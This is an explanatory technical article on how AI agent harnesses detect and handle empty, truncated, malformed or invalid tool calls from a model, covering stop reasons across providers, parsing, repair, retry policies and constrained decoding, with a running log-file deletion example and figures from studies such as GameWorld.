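# What agent harnesses do when a model's action is missing or malformed

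## The agent loop and the ways an action can be missing

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file, send a message or delete anything by itself. Engineers therefore write a second program, the harness, which sends the model requests, reads its replies, runs the actions specified in them and determines when to stop. The model and harness together make up an AI agent. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex have this structure, as do customer-service agents, the simulated players in many research experiments and some robots.

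The agent loop works only if the model's reply contains something the harness can carry out. It usually does, but a reply can also be empty, stop in the middle, or contain a request that no program can read, and the harness still has to do something next. Its default is what it does by rule in that situation. Joshi (2026) observes in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that builders make most of these decisions in code and rarely write them down. A default can change a model's score in an evaluation, and it can let an agent run for hours after an error that nobody saw.

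### One pass through the loop

Suppose a person asks an agent to delete the log files older than thirty days in the folder `/var/log/app`. The harness has two tools, that is, functions it can run when the model requests them: `list_files` and `delete_file`. It puts the person's instruction and a description of both tools into a request and sends this to the model. The reply contains a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Tool calls usually come in JSON, a notation of braces, names and values:

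`{"name": "list_files", "arguments": {"folder": "/var/log/app"}}`

The harness parses this text (turns it into data a program can use), checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right shape, runs the function and adds the list of files to the conversation. Then it sends the whole conversation back to the model. The next reply contains a call to `delete_file` with the path of the first old file, and the cycle repeats. Eventually a reply contains no tool call, only a sentence such as "I deleted the three old files." The harness shows this sentence to the person and returns control to them.

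Joshi uses "step" to mean one request to the model plus any tools the harness runs in response, and "turn" to mean all the steps from the message that starts the work until the harness hands back control. The example takes five steps (one listing, three deletions and one closing message) in one turn. Turns can be far longer, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, says the harness has to plan for the possibility of hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A system with no loop answers once and stops, so *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) classes it as a generator rather than an agent.

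The model only produces requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own". Anything that happens to the log files happens because the harness read some text and ran some code. In a loop like this one, the model also has no record of the work apart from the conversation that the harness sends. If the harness leaves an error out of that conversation, the model can learn of it only indirectly, for instance by listing the folder again and finding the file still there.

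### Six replies without a usable action

Take the second step of the example, where the harness needs this:

`{"name": "delete_file", "arguments": {"path": "/var/log/app/2026-09-14.log"}}`

Here are six things it might get instead. All of them are unusable outputs, but they fall into four classes.

An action is missing when the reply has no text or tool call, when it contains only text ("I'll delete the three old files now."), or when it is a refusal ("I can't delete these files, because an auditor may need them."). These replies are very different to a human reader, who would recognize the refusal as a clear answer. A harness that checks only for tool calls can't distinguish them from one another or from the closing message of a successful turn. The provider's stop reason, a field that gives the reason generation ended, only partly helps, because an empty reply can have the same stop reason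 as a normal answer, according to Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*.

A truncated output breaks off before its end because the reply hit a length limit or the connection dropped. The harness might receive only `{"name": "delete_file", "arguments": {"path": "/var/log/app/`. A parser rejects this fragment as it rejects bad JSON, but truncation is a separate problem because the model may have been halfway through a valid call. If the harness added the missing quotation mark and braces, it would get a readable call whose path is the entire log folder.

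A malformed action is complete, but the parser cannot read it. If the model leaves out the quotation marks around the path, a person can still tell what the call means, but a strict JSON parser fails at the first slash. An invalid action parses but cannot run, for example because it calls a tool that does not exist, such as `remove_logs`, or because the environment forbids it at that moment.

Harnesses often treat unparseable arguments and unknown tools differently, although Joshi reasonably puts them in one class because nothing ran in either case. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), an agent acts in text-based simulated worlds. If its reply lacks the required "Action:" label, the harness writes an artificial observation about the invalid format. If the action is readable but impossible, such as picking up a table, the agent gets the simulated world's own error message.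 The poker simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also has two rules for invalid actions. If the model gives a label other than fold, call or raise, the simulator asks it again. If the model chooses a known action that the rules of poker forbid at that point, the simulator changes it to a call, or to a fold if calling is also illegal.

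### The harness as a function

It helps to write this down a little more formally. Let *Y* be the set of all texts that the model could produce and *A* the set of actions that the harness can execute, with "do nothing" as one of them. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, describe the parser as a function that in this notation is

ψ : *Y* → *A* ∪ {⊥}

where ⊥ is a special symbol for "no action came out". They add that the surrounding system typically resolves ⊥ by a default action or a retry. That addition is the important part here, because a running program cannot execute ⊥. The harness as a whole is a different function,

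*H* : *Y* × *S* → *A* ∪ {ask again, end as finished, end as failed}

where *S* is the set of states the harness can be in (the conversation so far, the tools on offer, the number of attempts already made). If ψ(*y*) is an action that state *s* allows, then *H*(*y*, *s*) = ψ(*y*). In every other case *H*(*y*, *s*) = *d*(*y*, *s*), and *d* is the default.

*H* has a value for every possible input, because once a reply arrives, the program will run something, send another request or stop. (Hanging amounts to stopping without notice.) So a builder who never thought about empty replies has still set a default for them, which is whatever the code happens to do.

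Anthropic's guide describes a standard loop that continues while the stop reason is "tool_use" and exits on any other, and it tells developers to handle the other reasons themselves. If a developer only prints the last text after the loop exits, the program treats an empty reply, a refusal and a reply that hit the length limit as finished jobs by default, even though no line of the code mentions these cases.

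A harness can also accidentally treat an ordinary reply as a failure. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report from LangChain, a framework for building agents. The model had replied "Assistant, how can I help you today?", but the framework expected an action in a fixed format. Its default was to end the run as failed, so the program stopped with the error "Could not parse LLM output". Codex's loop would have accepted the same reply as a normal ending, because there a message without a tool call ends the turn.

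Two formal treatments of harnesses require more careful handling than this. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), every invalid string must lead to an explicit failure or recovery action. *Harness Policy Distillation* (2026) distinguishes fatal violations, which put the run in a permanent failure state, from recoverable errors, which become observations that the model receives in its next request.

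Asking again only postpones the choice, since the next reply may be unusable too. A retry rule therefore needs a limit and a fallback for when the limit is reached, and harnesses with retry rules differ in that fallback. The poker simulator stops with an error after 60 attempts. The code behind *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tries ten times by default, and can then enter the choice "GREEN" on the agent's behalf, which looks like an ordinary decision except for an error note in the field for the agent's reasoning. This fallback was never used with the model in the main experiments.

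### The possible defaults

Most harnesses combine a few of the following eight approaches. The entries describe harnesses that keep no extra record of what went wrong.

| Default | What reaches the model | What happens in the environment | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair: fix the text and run the result | The result of the repaired call | The action that the harness read into the text | An ordinary tool call |
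| Retry: ask the model again | The same request, sometimes with an error message | Nothing, though time passes | An extra request, or only the last attempt |
| No-op: do nothing and move on | The next observation | No action, while the environment may advance | A step with an empty action |
| Hold-last: repeat the previous action | The result of the repetition | The previous action, a second time | Two identical actions in a row |
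| Fixed or random action | The result of an action it did not choose | A valid action from a rule or a random draw | An ordinary action |
| Nudge: tell the model to continue or use a tool | A new message that the harness wrote | Nothing, though time passes | An extra message and an extra step |
| End as finished | Nothing further | It stays as the last action left it | A completed turn |
| End as failed | Nothing further | It stays as the last action left it | A failed turn, ideally with a reason |

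The effect of a default depends heavily on the environment. For the log files, a no-op does almost no harm because old files stay where they are. In the simulated clinic of *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026), a reply without a readable action also executes nothing, but it uses up one of the agent's turns with the patient record, which the designers rely on as a penalty. The effect of ending the turn also depends on the environment. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the convention of coding agents to robots, so a reply with no tool call ends the task. If the model returns an empty reply partway through, the robot stops before finishing the job.

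An action substituted by the harness can still be a good one. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) describes agents that help restore power after an outage. A failed request to the model, a reply without text, invalid JSON, an invalid index and an action outside the permitted set all trigger a deterministic fallback. If the model was supposed to choose a plan, the fallback scores each candidate and takes the highest-scoring one. It adds points for restored load and restored critical customers and subtracts points for voltage and line-loading violations. The resulting plan may well be sensible, so a good outcome is no evidence that the model chose anything. Some designers rule out such substitution. *MANTA* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating agents whose harness ends its loop when text arrives without a tool call. According to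 that description, "the runtime never fabricates tool calls after the fact".

### A bad output is different from a failed tool

A tool can also fail after the model makes a valid call. Suppose the model asks to delete the right file, using the right syntax, and the operating system returns "permission denied". The harness had an action and executed it, so it doesn't need a default for a missing action. The error is information about the environment, and the harness should include it in the next request like any other result.

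Joshi lists thirteen ways a tool call can end and separates tool errors from calls the harness could not run. If the tool ran and reported an error, the model gets the error text. If the harness could not parse the arguments or find the tool, the model gets a message that nothing ran, with the reason and instructions for resending the call.

The difference affects what the harness can safely do next. *From Prompt to Harness* (Li, 2026) bases recovery on the last stage that the harness can confirm. Before the harness hands a call to a tool, it can correct or reject the call without changing the environment. Afterwards, the call may have taken effect even if an error followed, so Li calls for an inspection before any replay when the status is uncertain. For example, a deletion that timed out may have gone through. Repeating it does little harm, but repeating a payment could be harmful. Li also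 notes that one reply can contain both a call to an unknown tool and a valid call. Li's harness rejects the first, runs the second and returns a separate observation for each, so the function *H* applies to individual calls.

In practice, the interfaces between models and tools don't cleanly separate the model's mistakes from other failures. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives developers a single flag, `is_error`, and illustrates it with both a weather service that is down and a call that lacks its required location. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has two channels for errors, divided by whether the model is likely to be able to correct the problem. Its "protocol errors" include unknown tools and malformed requests, which may be the model's fault, as well as server errors, which are not. Its "tool execution errors" include both a date in the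 wrong format and a failure of the service behind the tool. Under the protocol, harnesses should pass execution errors on to the model and may pass on protocol errors.

The boundary between protocol errors and tool execution errors has also moved. The older wording put "invalid arguments" in the first category and "invalid input data" in the second, an ambiguity that the proposal *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* set out to remove. *Errors*, a page in the documentation for one of the Model Context Protocol's software libraries, defines a protocol error as a response "the model never sees". A tool server could therefore answer a call to `remove_logs` with a protocol error that reaches only the harness, which would again have to decide what to write in the next request. This also means that counting error flags doesn't give a reliable count of unusable outputs.

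Finally, some failures fit neither description. A call passes through several programs on its way from the model to the tool, and *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) points out that any of them can alter it without notice, for example by changing the backslashes in a command. The wrong action then takes place even though the model's output was fine and the tool worked. In other cases the call is readable but ambiguous. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* describes a request to replace a piece of text that occurs several times in a program, where a naive editor changes every occurrence. The paper proposes sending the ambiguity back to the model before anything runs, which applies the retry row of the table to a call that parsed without error.

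## How a harness recognises a missing, cut-off or malformed action

A default takes effect only if the harness detects that the reply contained no usable action. In practice, the parser ψ is a chain of checks rather than a single function, and these checks are spread over the provider, the software that serves the model, a client library and the harness itself. Once the reply ends, the harness reads the reason it ended. Some program then finds the tool call, parses its arguments and compares them with the tool's schema, a formal description of the arguments the tool takes. The last check is whether the environment permits the action at that moment. If one check misses a failure, the next one receives what looks like a good reply.

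### The end of the stream

Most harnesses receive a reply as a stream of small pieces while the model is still generating it. The stream may close because the reply is finished or because the connection dropped. The text can look the same in both cases, so a harness can only tell them apart by the information sent at the end of the stream. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the stop reason is null when a message opens and gets its value in a later `message_delta` event. OpenAI sends the final response in a `response.completed` or `response.incomplete` event, according to a code comment in the client program *sofos 0.2.10*. In Google's format, documented in Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, an empty finish reason means that the model has not stopped generating.

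A stream that closes without a stop reason is therefore a truncated output, however complete its text looks, but a harness can still treat it as complete. Joshi found that Crewroom, the desktop harness he built, displayed such a reply and stored it as complete. His tests for cut-off replies had passed, but they covered only the cuts that the harness recognized. He now recommends tests that close scripted streams after some text, in the middle of a call, and after a heartbeat (a signal that only keeps the connection alive), then check that no half-written call ran.

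Some harnesses run a tool call before the model's reply has ended. In the log-file example, a harness could save a few seconds by running `list_files` as soon as its arguments are complete. Joshi's rule is that only read-only calls may start early, so `delete_file` has to wait for the full reply, which can still break off or turn into a refusal.

A request that fails outright is much easier to recognize, because the provider returns an HTTP error code in the 400s or 500s and there is no reply to interpret.

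### The stop reason

After a reply ends, the stop reason is the easiest evidence for a harness to check when classifying it. The three large providers divide the cases differently. OpenAI's Responses API, which it recommends for its reasoning models, has no single stop-reason field, so a harness has to combine the response's status, the reason given when a response is incomplete, and the types of the output items.

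| What happened | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal end | `end_turn`, or `stop_sequence` at a stopping text that the developer chose | Status `completed` | `STOP` |
| Tool call | `tool_use` | A `function_call` item in the output | `STOP`, with a function call in the content |
| Length limit | `max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded` | Status `incomplete`, reason `max_output_tokens` | `MAX_TOKENS` |
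| Refusal or content filter | `refusal` | A `refusal` item, or status `incomplete` with reason `content_filter` | `SAFETY`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` and others |
| Malformed call | No value | No value | `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL`, or `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL` for an undeclared function |

Anthropic tells developers to resend the request with a higher limit if the length limit cut off a tool call, and usually to try another Claude model after a refusal. The value `pause_turn` means that a loop of tools on Anthropic's servers has reached its iteration limit (ten by default). The harness should then send the reply back so that the model can continue. A harness that treats every value except `tool_use` as a final answer would stop there with the work unfinished.

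Similarly, Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* describes a finish reason called `CONTINUATION` for Gemini 4 models, which applies when a reply reaches the limit for one request (65,536 tokens when streaming) before it is finished. The harness should resend the original request with a continuation token and without the partial text. Google's software library does this by default, but a harness that calls the API directly has to do it itself. Google Cloud's reference page for the response doesn't list `CONTINUATION`, so a developer who worked from that list would not have planned for it.

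Only Google has a specific finish reason for malformed calls, `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL`. This makes them easy to detect, but it can make recovery harder, because Google has already tried to parse the call and may not pass on the text that failed. A developer's report, *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL on function-response continuation with large context*, describes a conversation in which the first tool call worked and ended with `STOP`. The next reply ended with `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` and contained one empty piece of text, no call and no error. A harness that reads only the text would see an empty reply. In *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL finish reason happens too frequently with vertex AI*, another developer asks Google to return these calls as ordinary replies, so that an application can explain the mistake to the model.

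According to Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, a tool call may come out malformed if the prompt requires the model to write structured text, such as XML, immediately before it. Google's preferred workaround is to have the model put its notes into a separate function call. Google also tells developers to check the finish reason every time.

Client libraries translate stop reasons before passing them to the harness, and an accurate one can get lost in the process. A bug report on the site of Drupal, a system for building websites, shows a library crashing on `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL` because the value was not in its list. The library behind *Enum StopReason* avoids the crash by turning every unknown value into "Other", but it discards the original. Its list has no entry for `model_context_window_exceeded`, so a harness that uses it can't tell that such a reply was truncated. LangChain4j's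 *Enum Class FinishReason* has five values, none of them for a malformed call. OGX's *openai responses limitations*, which documents a server that imitates OpenAI's interface, lists the reason for incomplete responses as "Not Implemented". Crashing is arguably the best of these behaviors because it makes the problem visible.

### Empty replies and hidden reasoning

Many models generate hidden reasoning before they write anything visible. OpenAI counts these reasoning tokens toward the output limit and warns that a reply can reach the limit before it produces any visible output. The developer then pays for an empty reply. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out with these models.

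This has confused developers. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a team saw events for reasoning but none for text. They worked out the cause after noticing that every stalled reply had used exactly 2,048 output tokens. *Responses API* (2026) describes the same symptom in the finished response, whose output contained reasoning items but no message.

A reply like this is truncated, though it looks like a missing action. If the harness defaults to telling the model to continue under the same limit, it may well get another empty reply. It should therefore check the stop reason before it looks for text.

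Token counts also help. Anthropic describes a different kind of empty reply, which ends with `end_turn` after two or three tokens because the model has treated its turn as complete. The harness can cause this by adding text after a tool result, since the model picks up the pattern that a user message follows every tool call. An empty reply of three tokens therefore needs different treatment from one of 2,048 tokens. The count may also be the only sign that a response was cut off. *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens* describes a response cut off under a 200-token limit, with a status of complete and a null value in the field for the reason. A harness could still catch this by comparing the tokens used with the limit it had set.

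### Finding the call in the reply

Providers' interfaces return a tool call in its own field, separate from the text. The model generates a single sequence of tokens, so a program has to find the call in that sequence and put it in the field. When a company runs a model itself, the serving engine, the software that runs the model and answers requests, does this. According to Red Hat, this parsing is error-prone because models write calls in different formats. One model may wrap its call in tags, another may write plain JSON with different field names, and a third may write something like `get_weather(city="Boston")` after a special marker. The parser has to know in advance which format to expect.

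Red Hat describes four parsing errors, which would affect the log-file agent in different ways. If the parser looks for tags that the model didn't use, it finds no call, and the harness treats the reply as a final message. If the parser expects the label "arguments" and the model writes "parameters", the tool can run with empty or wrong values. If the parser reads only the first of three deletions, two old files are left undeleted. The parser can also take an argument from the model's reasoning instead of from the call. If the model reasons that it must keep `current.log` and then asks to delete an older file, the harness could delete `current.log` instead.

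Red Hat gives no figures, so it is unclear how common these errors are. The mechanism is convincing, though, and it also explains why an agent can break when nobody has changed the harness, because a model update can change the format so that the old parser no longer fits. When the parser misses a call, the harness receives what looks like a response with no call, so anyone who measures the model through such a server will blame the model.

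Harness code can lose calls in the same way. Google's function-calling guide says that a reply may contain several calls and warns developers not to rely on a call's position. But a JavaScript loop in the same guide takes the first call from the list, runs it and adds only that call to the conversation. A harness that copies this loop will silently drop any further calls, and the conversation the model sees next will have no record of them.

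A harness can also mistake a pending call for a failed one. When a Claude model requests a tool that runs on Anthropic's servers together with one that the harness runs, the reply can contain the server call without a result. Anthropic runs that call during the next request, and tells developers to return results only for their own tools.

### Parsing the arguments and checking them

OpenAI's API returns the arguments of a tool call as a string that should contain JSON, so the harness has to parse them. Malformed JSON is usually easy to notice because a strict parser raises an error.

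A strict parser also rejects a JSON object that breaks off before its closing brace, but a truncated call can still get through in several ways. A lenient parser may add the missing characters. The cut may fall between two calls, so that the first parses and the second is missing. Or the tool may take plain text instead of JSON. OpenAI's *function calling* describes custom tools of this kind. Plain text has no closing brace, so a cut can go unnoticed. If the model is writing `rm -r /var/log/app/archive` and the reply ends after `app`, the result is a valid command that deletes the whole `app` folder instead of only `archive`.

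For this reason, a harness shouldn't treat a successful parse as proof that a call is complete. When a reply hits the length limit, Anthropic's example code checks whether the last block is a tool call and, if so, repeats the request without running the call. A half-written call has the same block type as a finished one, so a harness that looks only for tool-call blocks could run it. OpenAI also attaches a status to individual calls, which can be "incomplete".

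The harness next checks the arguments against the tool's schema. `{"folder": "/var/log/app"}` is valid JSON, but `delete_file` needs a `path`. If the harness skips this check, the function will probably crash when it runs, and the log will record the model's mistake as a tool failure. Errors in optional arguments are harder to notice, because if the parser drops the argument or the model misnames it, the function may run with its default value.

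### Invalid actions in GameWorld

A call can pass all these checks and still specify an action the environment forbids. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, along with failures from the earlier stages. Its benchmark has 34 browser games with 170 tasks and allows at most 100 actions per task. The study tested 18 combinations of a model and an interface. In the computer-use interface, the model controls the keyboard and mouse directly. In the semantic interface, it chooses named actions such as `move_left`, which the harness translates into key presses or clicks.

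The harness looks up each named action, ignoring capitalization and accepting known aliases. Then it checks whether the resulting key press or click is legal for the player's role. A mouse click in a keyboard-only game fails this check, as does `craft_a_workbench()` in a game that has no such action. The invalid action rate over all runs *r* is

IAR = 1 − (Σ*ᵣ* valid actions in *r*) / (Σ*ᵣ* proposed actions in *r*)

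Ouyang and colleagues distinguish "no tool call", where the harness found no executable call, from "out of space", where the call was not one of the legal actions. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | Interface | Invalid | No tool call | Out of space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | Semantic | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Semantic | 2.7 | 2.7 | <0.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Computer use | 0.4 | <0.1 | 0.4 |
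| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Computer use | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, Qwen3-VL-Plus | Both | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | Semantic | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6, Seed-1.8 | Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Computer-Use, OpenAI-Computer-Use | Computer use | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5 | Semantic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The published mean is 0.8%, although the plain average of the 18 combinations is about 0.65%. Neither number is very informative, because two combinations account for almost all of the unusable outputs. Half of the combinations had a rate of 0.0%, even though these models are already some way behind current ones. Unusable outputs are rare for a strong model with a well-built interface.

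Rare failures still matter in long runs. If 0.1% of actions are invalid and failures are independent, a 300-action run has about a 26% chance of containing at least one invalid action. At GLM-4.6V's rate, a game that uses all 100 actions would contain about eight invalid actions.

The rate seems to be only partly a measure of how well a model follows instructions, which is how Ouyang and colleagues treat it. Their "no tool call" category includes replies that broke off because the reasoning was too long, and those depend on the token limit as well as on the model. Their "out of space" category mixes forbidden actions with calls that have missing or malformed arguments. The rate also depends on the interface. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B had a rate of 2.7% with one interface and less than 0.1% with the other.

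### Constrained decoding and forced calls

So far the checks have come after generation. Constrained decoding applies the format rules during generation, which makes most malformed calls impossible. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Let *p*(*t* | *x*) be the probability of token *t* after the text *x*, and let *C*(*x*) be the set of tokens after which the text can still become a valid call. The constrained system draws the next token from

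*q*(*t* | *x*) = *p*(*t* | *x*) / Σ*ᵤ*∈*C*(*x*) *p*(*u* | *x*) if *t* is in *C*(*x*), and 0 otherwise.

In the log-file example, after `{"name": "` the model can only choose tokens that begin `list_files` or `delete_file`. It can't call `remove_logs` or leave out the quotation marks around the path.

Providers offer schema enforcement as a setting. With `strict: true`, OpenAI promises that a call's arguments will follow the schema, provided the schema uses only a supported subset of the notation. Google has four modes. In AUTO, the model chooses between text and a call. VALIDATED allows the same choice but enforces the schema, and Google states that it produces fewer malformed calls than AUTO. ANY enforces the schema and requires a call every time, and NONE forbids calls. AUTO is the default when a developer supplies only custom functions, so the developer has to select a mode that enforces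 the schema. In OpenAI's format, `tool_choice: "required"` also forces a call, according to Modular's documentation for servers that follow that format.

Under all of these settings, a token limit can still cut off a reply. Constrained decoding ensures that the text *can* still become a valid call, but the reply may end before it does. Long arguments seem to be a particular problem. Rajabov's *We spent a week debugging Gemini API in production* reports that Google's ANY mode returned `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` with no output when arguments contained large strings, typically over 1,000 characters. This is one developer's experience, and the cause is unknown. Forbidding calls may not be reliable either. In *How do I terminate a langchain style loops in Gemini*, a developer set the mode to NONE and got `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL`. A harness that uses these modes still needs a default way to handle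 unusable outputs.

Constrained decoding also doesn't ensure that a value is right. The path of a file the person wants to keep is as valid a string as the path of an old log. The constraint can even hide missing information. If a required argument is unknown, an unconstrained model might leave it out or ask the person, and the harness would detect that something was missing. Once the model has started a constrained call, it has to write some value, and an invented date in the right format passes every check in this section.

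Forced calls also prevent the model from declining to act. Suppose the harness requires a call at every step and offers only `list_files` and `delete_file`. After deleting the three old files, the model can't report that it has finished, refuse to continue or ask a question. It can only list the folder again or delete another file. Designers can restore the missing options by making them into tools. According to the developer who tried NONE, Google's command-line agent has a tool called `complete_task` for ending its loop, and GameWorld's semantic interface includes a `no_op` action for doing nothing. The harness can then recognise and log a choice not to act, which no longer looks like an empty reply.

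## Repairing the output or asking the model again

When a harness detects an unusable output, it can try to recover the intended action by repairing the text or asking the model again. Repair is fast and avoids another request, but the harness may infer the wrong action. If the harness asks again, the choice of action stays with the model, which may well produce the same bad reply.

### Repairs with one reading and with two

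Most repairs correct small formatting problems. If a model wraps its JSON in a code fence (the backticks that mark code in chat text), the harness strips the fence. It can also add a missing bracket, turn the string "30" into the number 30, or match the misspelled tool name `deletefile` to `delete_file`. Chen and colleagues describe a repair in LangChain for models that put the label "SQLQuery:" in front of a database query. The library now removes the label before running the query.

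Joshi's rule is to repair a malformed call only when it has exactly one possible reading. This call meets the condition:

`{"name": "delete_file", "arguments": {"path": "/var/log/app/2026-09-14.log"}`

A `delete_file` call may be missing its final brace. If the stop reason shows a normal end and the tool takes only a path, nothing else can be missing, so adding the brace doesn't change which file the call would delete.

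Now suppose the harness also has a tool called `move_file`, which moves a file to an archive folder unless the call names another destination, and the model writes this:

`{"name": "remove_file", "arguments": {"path": "/var/log/app/2026-09-14.log"}}`

Suppose a model calls `remove_file`, but no tool has that name. A fuzzy matcher that compares spelling picks `move_file`, because the two names differ by only two letters. A matcher that compares meaning picks `delete_file`. Either repair gives a valid call that runs without an error, so the log would show an ordinary action even if the matcher chose the wrong tool. The harness should send this call back to the model.

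Type conversion can have the same problem. If a tool expects a date and the model writes "04/09/2026", the harness has to choose between April 9 and September 4. If the harness chooses wrongly, a cleanup job could delete five months of extra logs.

Filling in a missing value is also a repair, even when it is unintentional. In a bug report on CrewAI, another framework for building agents, the model called a tool for asking a coworker a question but didn't specify the coworker. The harness filled in Python's empty value, `None`, and ran the tool, which crashed with an error about a "NoneType" object. A tool that accepted the empty value would have run instead of crashing. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, had a similar problem with missing file paths, and its developers fixed it by making the program reject such calls before running them.

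### Edits that land in the wrong place

The best evidence on tolerant readings of a model's output comes from code editing. A coding agent often describes an edit by quoting the old code and giving its replacement. The harness must then find the quoted code in the file. If the file has changed slightly since the model read it, the harness can refuse the edit or accept an approximate match.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested edits under different matching rules. The study determined the correct results of 640 edits to 224 Python files in advance, then changed the files' indentation or shifted their lines before applying the edits. Comparing the outcomes with the correct results revealed silent failures, where an edit went to the wrong place without raising an error. The table gives the results for the altered files. In the remaining cases, the harness refused the edit.

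| How the harness finds the place | Correct edits | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the quoted code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Match that ignores differences in whitespace | 57.1% | 0% |
| Fuzzy match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, which quotes surrounding lines | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Fuzzy matching correctly applied most of the edits that exact matching rejected, but it never rejected an edit, so all its mistakes were silent. Its silent-failure rate rose to 39.3% for edits that changed several places in a file, because each place had less quoted code to identify it. These results come from stress tests on altered files, and all five methods worked every time on unaltered files. An agent would face conditions closer to the stress tests if people or other agents were changing the same files.

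Exact and whitespace-insensitive matching had no silent failures because the harness refused an edit when the quoted code occurred more than once. When Althoubi's harness took the first match instead, their silent-failure rates rose to 2.0% and 2.3%. Even in unaltered files, 12.7% of edits that named a function changed a different function with the same name. A method that required a minimum amount of quoted code and refused ambiguous matches had one silent failure in 8,320 trials.

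Strict checks also reject some good actions. In a separate test on shell commands, Althoubi's checker caught 95.8% of invalid commands but rejected 10% of valid ones, in every case because it had failed to extract a real option from the tool's help text. Strict checking is usually still worthwhile if the model can try again, because a wrong edit can do much more harm than an extra request.

The model still has to recover from the refusal. In one Gemini CLI bug report, the agent tried to replace text that was not in the file. The harness correctly refused and returned an error, but the agent read the file again and made the same mistake. It repeated this until it reached the iteration limit or the user closed the session.

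### Three ways to ask again

The simplest retry sends the same request again. The harness leaves the bad reply out of the conversation, so the model doesn't see it. This makes sense when the failure was due to chance, such as a dropped connection or an unlucky sample from the model.

The harness can instead keep the bad reply and add an error message, for example "The arguments were not valid JSON. Nothing ran. Send the call again with quotation marks around the path." The model then has some information about the error, but the next request the harness sends it also contains the bad call.

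A third method removes the failed attempt from the history before asking the model again. Harnesses may do this after a tool rejects a call that was already part of the conversation. Unless the harness adds a short note about what went wrong, the model receives the same request as before the failure, so this is the first kind of retry done at a later stage.

Removing the wrong part of the history can be worse than not retrying at all. In Gemini-CLI issue 7223, which Chen and colleagues describe, the model returned an empty reply, often after a tool had loaded many files into the conversation. The harness then dropped the user's most recent prompt and continued without showing an error. A later workaround made the harness retry automatically. If every retry fails, the user now sees "The model failed to respond after multiple attempts."

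### The rules in some current harnesses

Harnesses differ in what triggers a retry, what they add to the request and when they stop retrying. According to the code walkthrough *SWE agent DEEP DIVE*, the software-repair harness SWE-agent retries after three kinds of error: an unreadable format, a blocked command and a Bash syntax error. The smaller mini-SWE-agent has no separate retry count for format errors. It adds the error to the conversation and continues until the run reaches its step or cost limit, as *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) explains.

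Narrative's *structured output retries exhausted* describes a data platform that checks an agent's final answer against a schema. If the check fails, the platform gives the model the rejected answer and the validator's explanation.

| Harness | What triggers the retry | What the model receives | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Unreadable format, blocked command or Bash syntax error | An error message from a template | Three attempts by default |
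| mini-SWE-agent | Unreadable format | The conversation with the error added | Only the run's step or cost limit |
| Gemini CLI | Empty reply | The request again | Several attempts, then a visible error |
| Gemini CLI | Bad tool arguments | Often the tool's error as a result | The iteration limit |
| Narrative | Final answer that does not fit the schema | The rejected answer and the reason | Ten retries, separate from the step limit |

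LangChain is harder to summarize because developers assemble their own agents from its parts. In the bug reports that Chen and colleagues collected, most of LangChain's parsing failures crashed the run. LangChain also offers add-on components that handle tool errors and retry tool calls. A reader therefore can't infer an agent's retry rule from the fact that it uses LangChain.

Agno, a related framework, lets developers trigger a retry from their own code. According to Agno's *retry agent run*, the error text goes into the tool result, the run continues, and the session keeps all messages. mini-SWE-agent also keeps all messages. Its project page, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, describes a "completely linear history" in which each step only adds messages. This makes debugging easier because the record contains exactly what the model received, but it also leaves every failed attempt in the model's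 context.

The choice of limit can affect an evaluation. In mini-SWE-agent, a malformed reply counts toward the same limit as useful work, so a model that often formats replies badly has fewer steps left for the task. Narrative's separate limit avoids this, but a run that reaches it has used 11 inference jobs on one answer.

### How much retries should help

Suppose each attempt fails with probability *e*, independently of the others. A harness that allows *k* retries makes at most *k* + 1 attempts, and the probability that all of them fail is

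*P*(all fail) = *e*^(*k* + 1)

If each reply, including a retry, has a one-in-ten chance of being unusable and the harness allows three retries, about one step in 10,000 would end without an action. A run of 300 steps would have about a 3% chance of containing such a step. With a failure rate of *e* and up to *k* retries, the average number of requests per step is (1 − *e*^(*k* + 1)) / (1 − *e*). Here that would be about 1.11, so retries would add about 11% to the number of requests.

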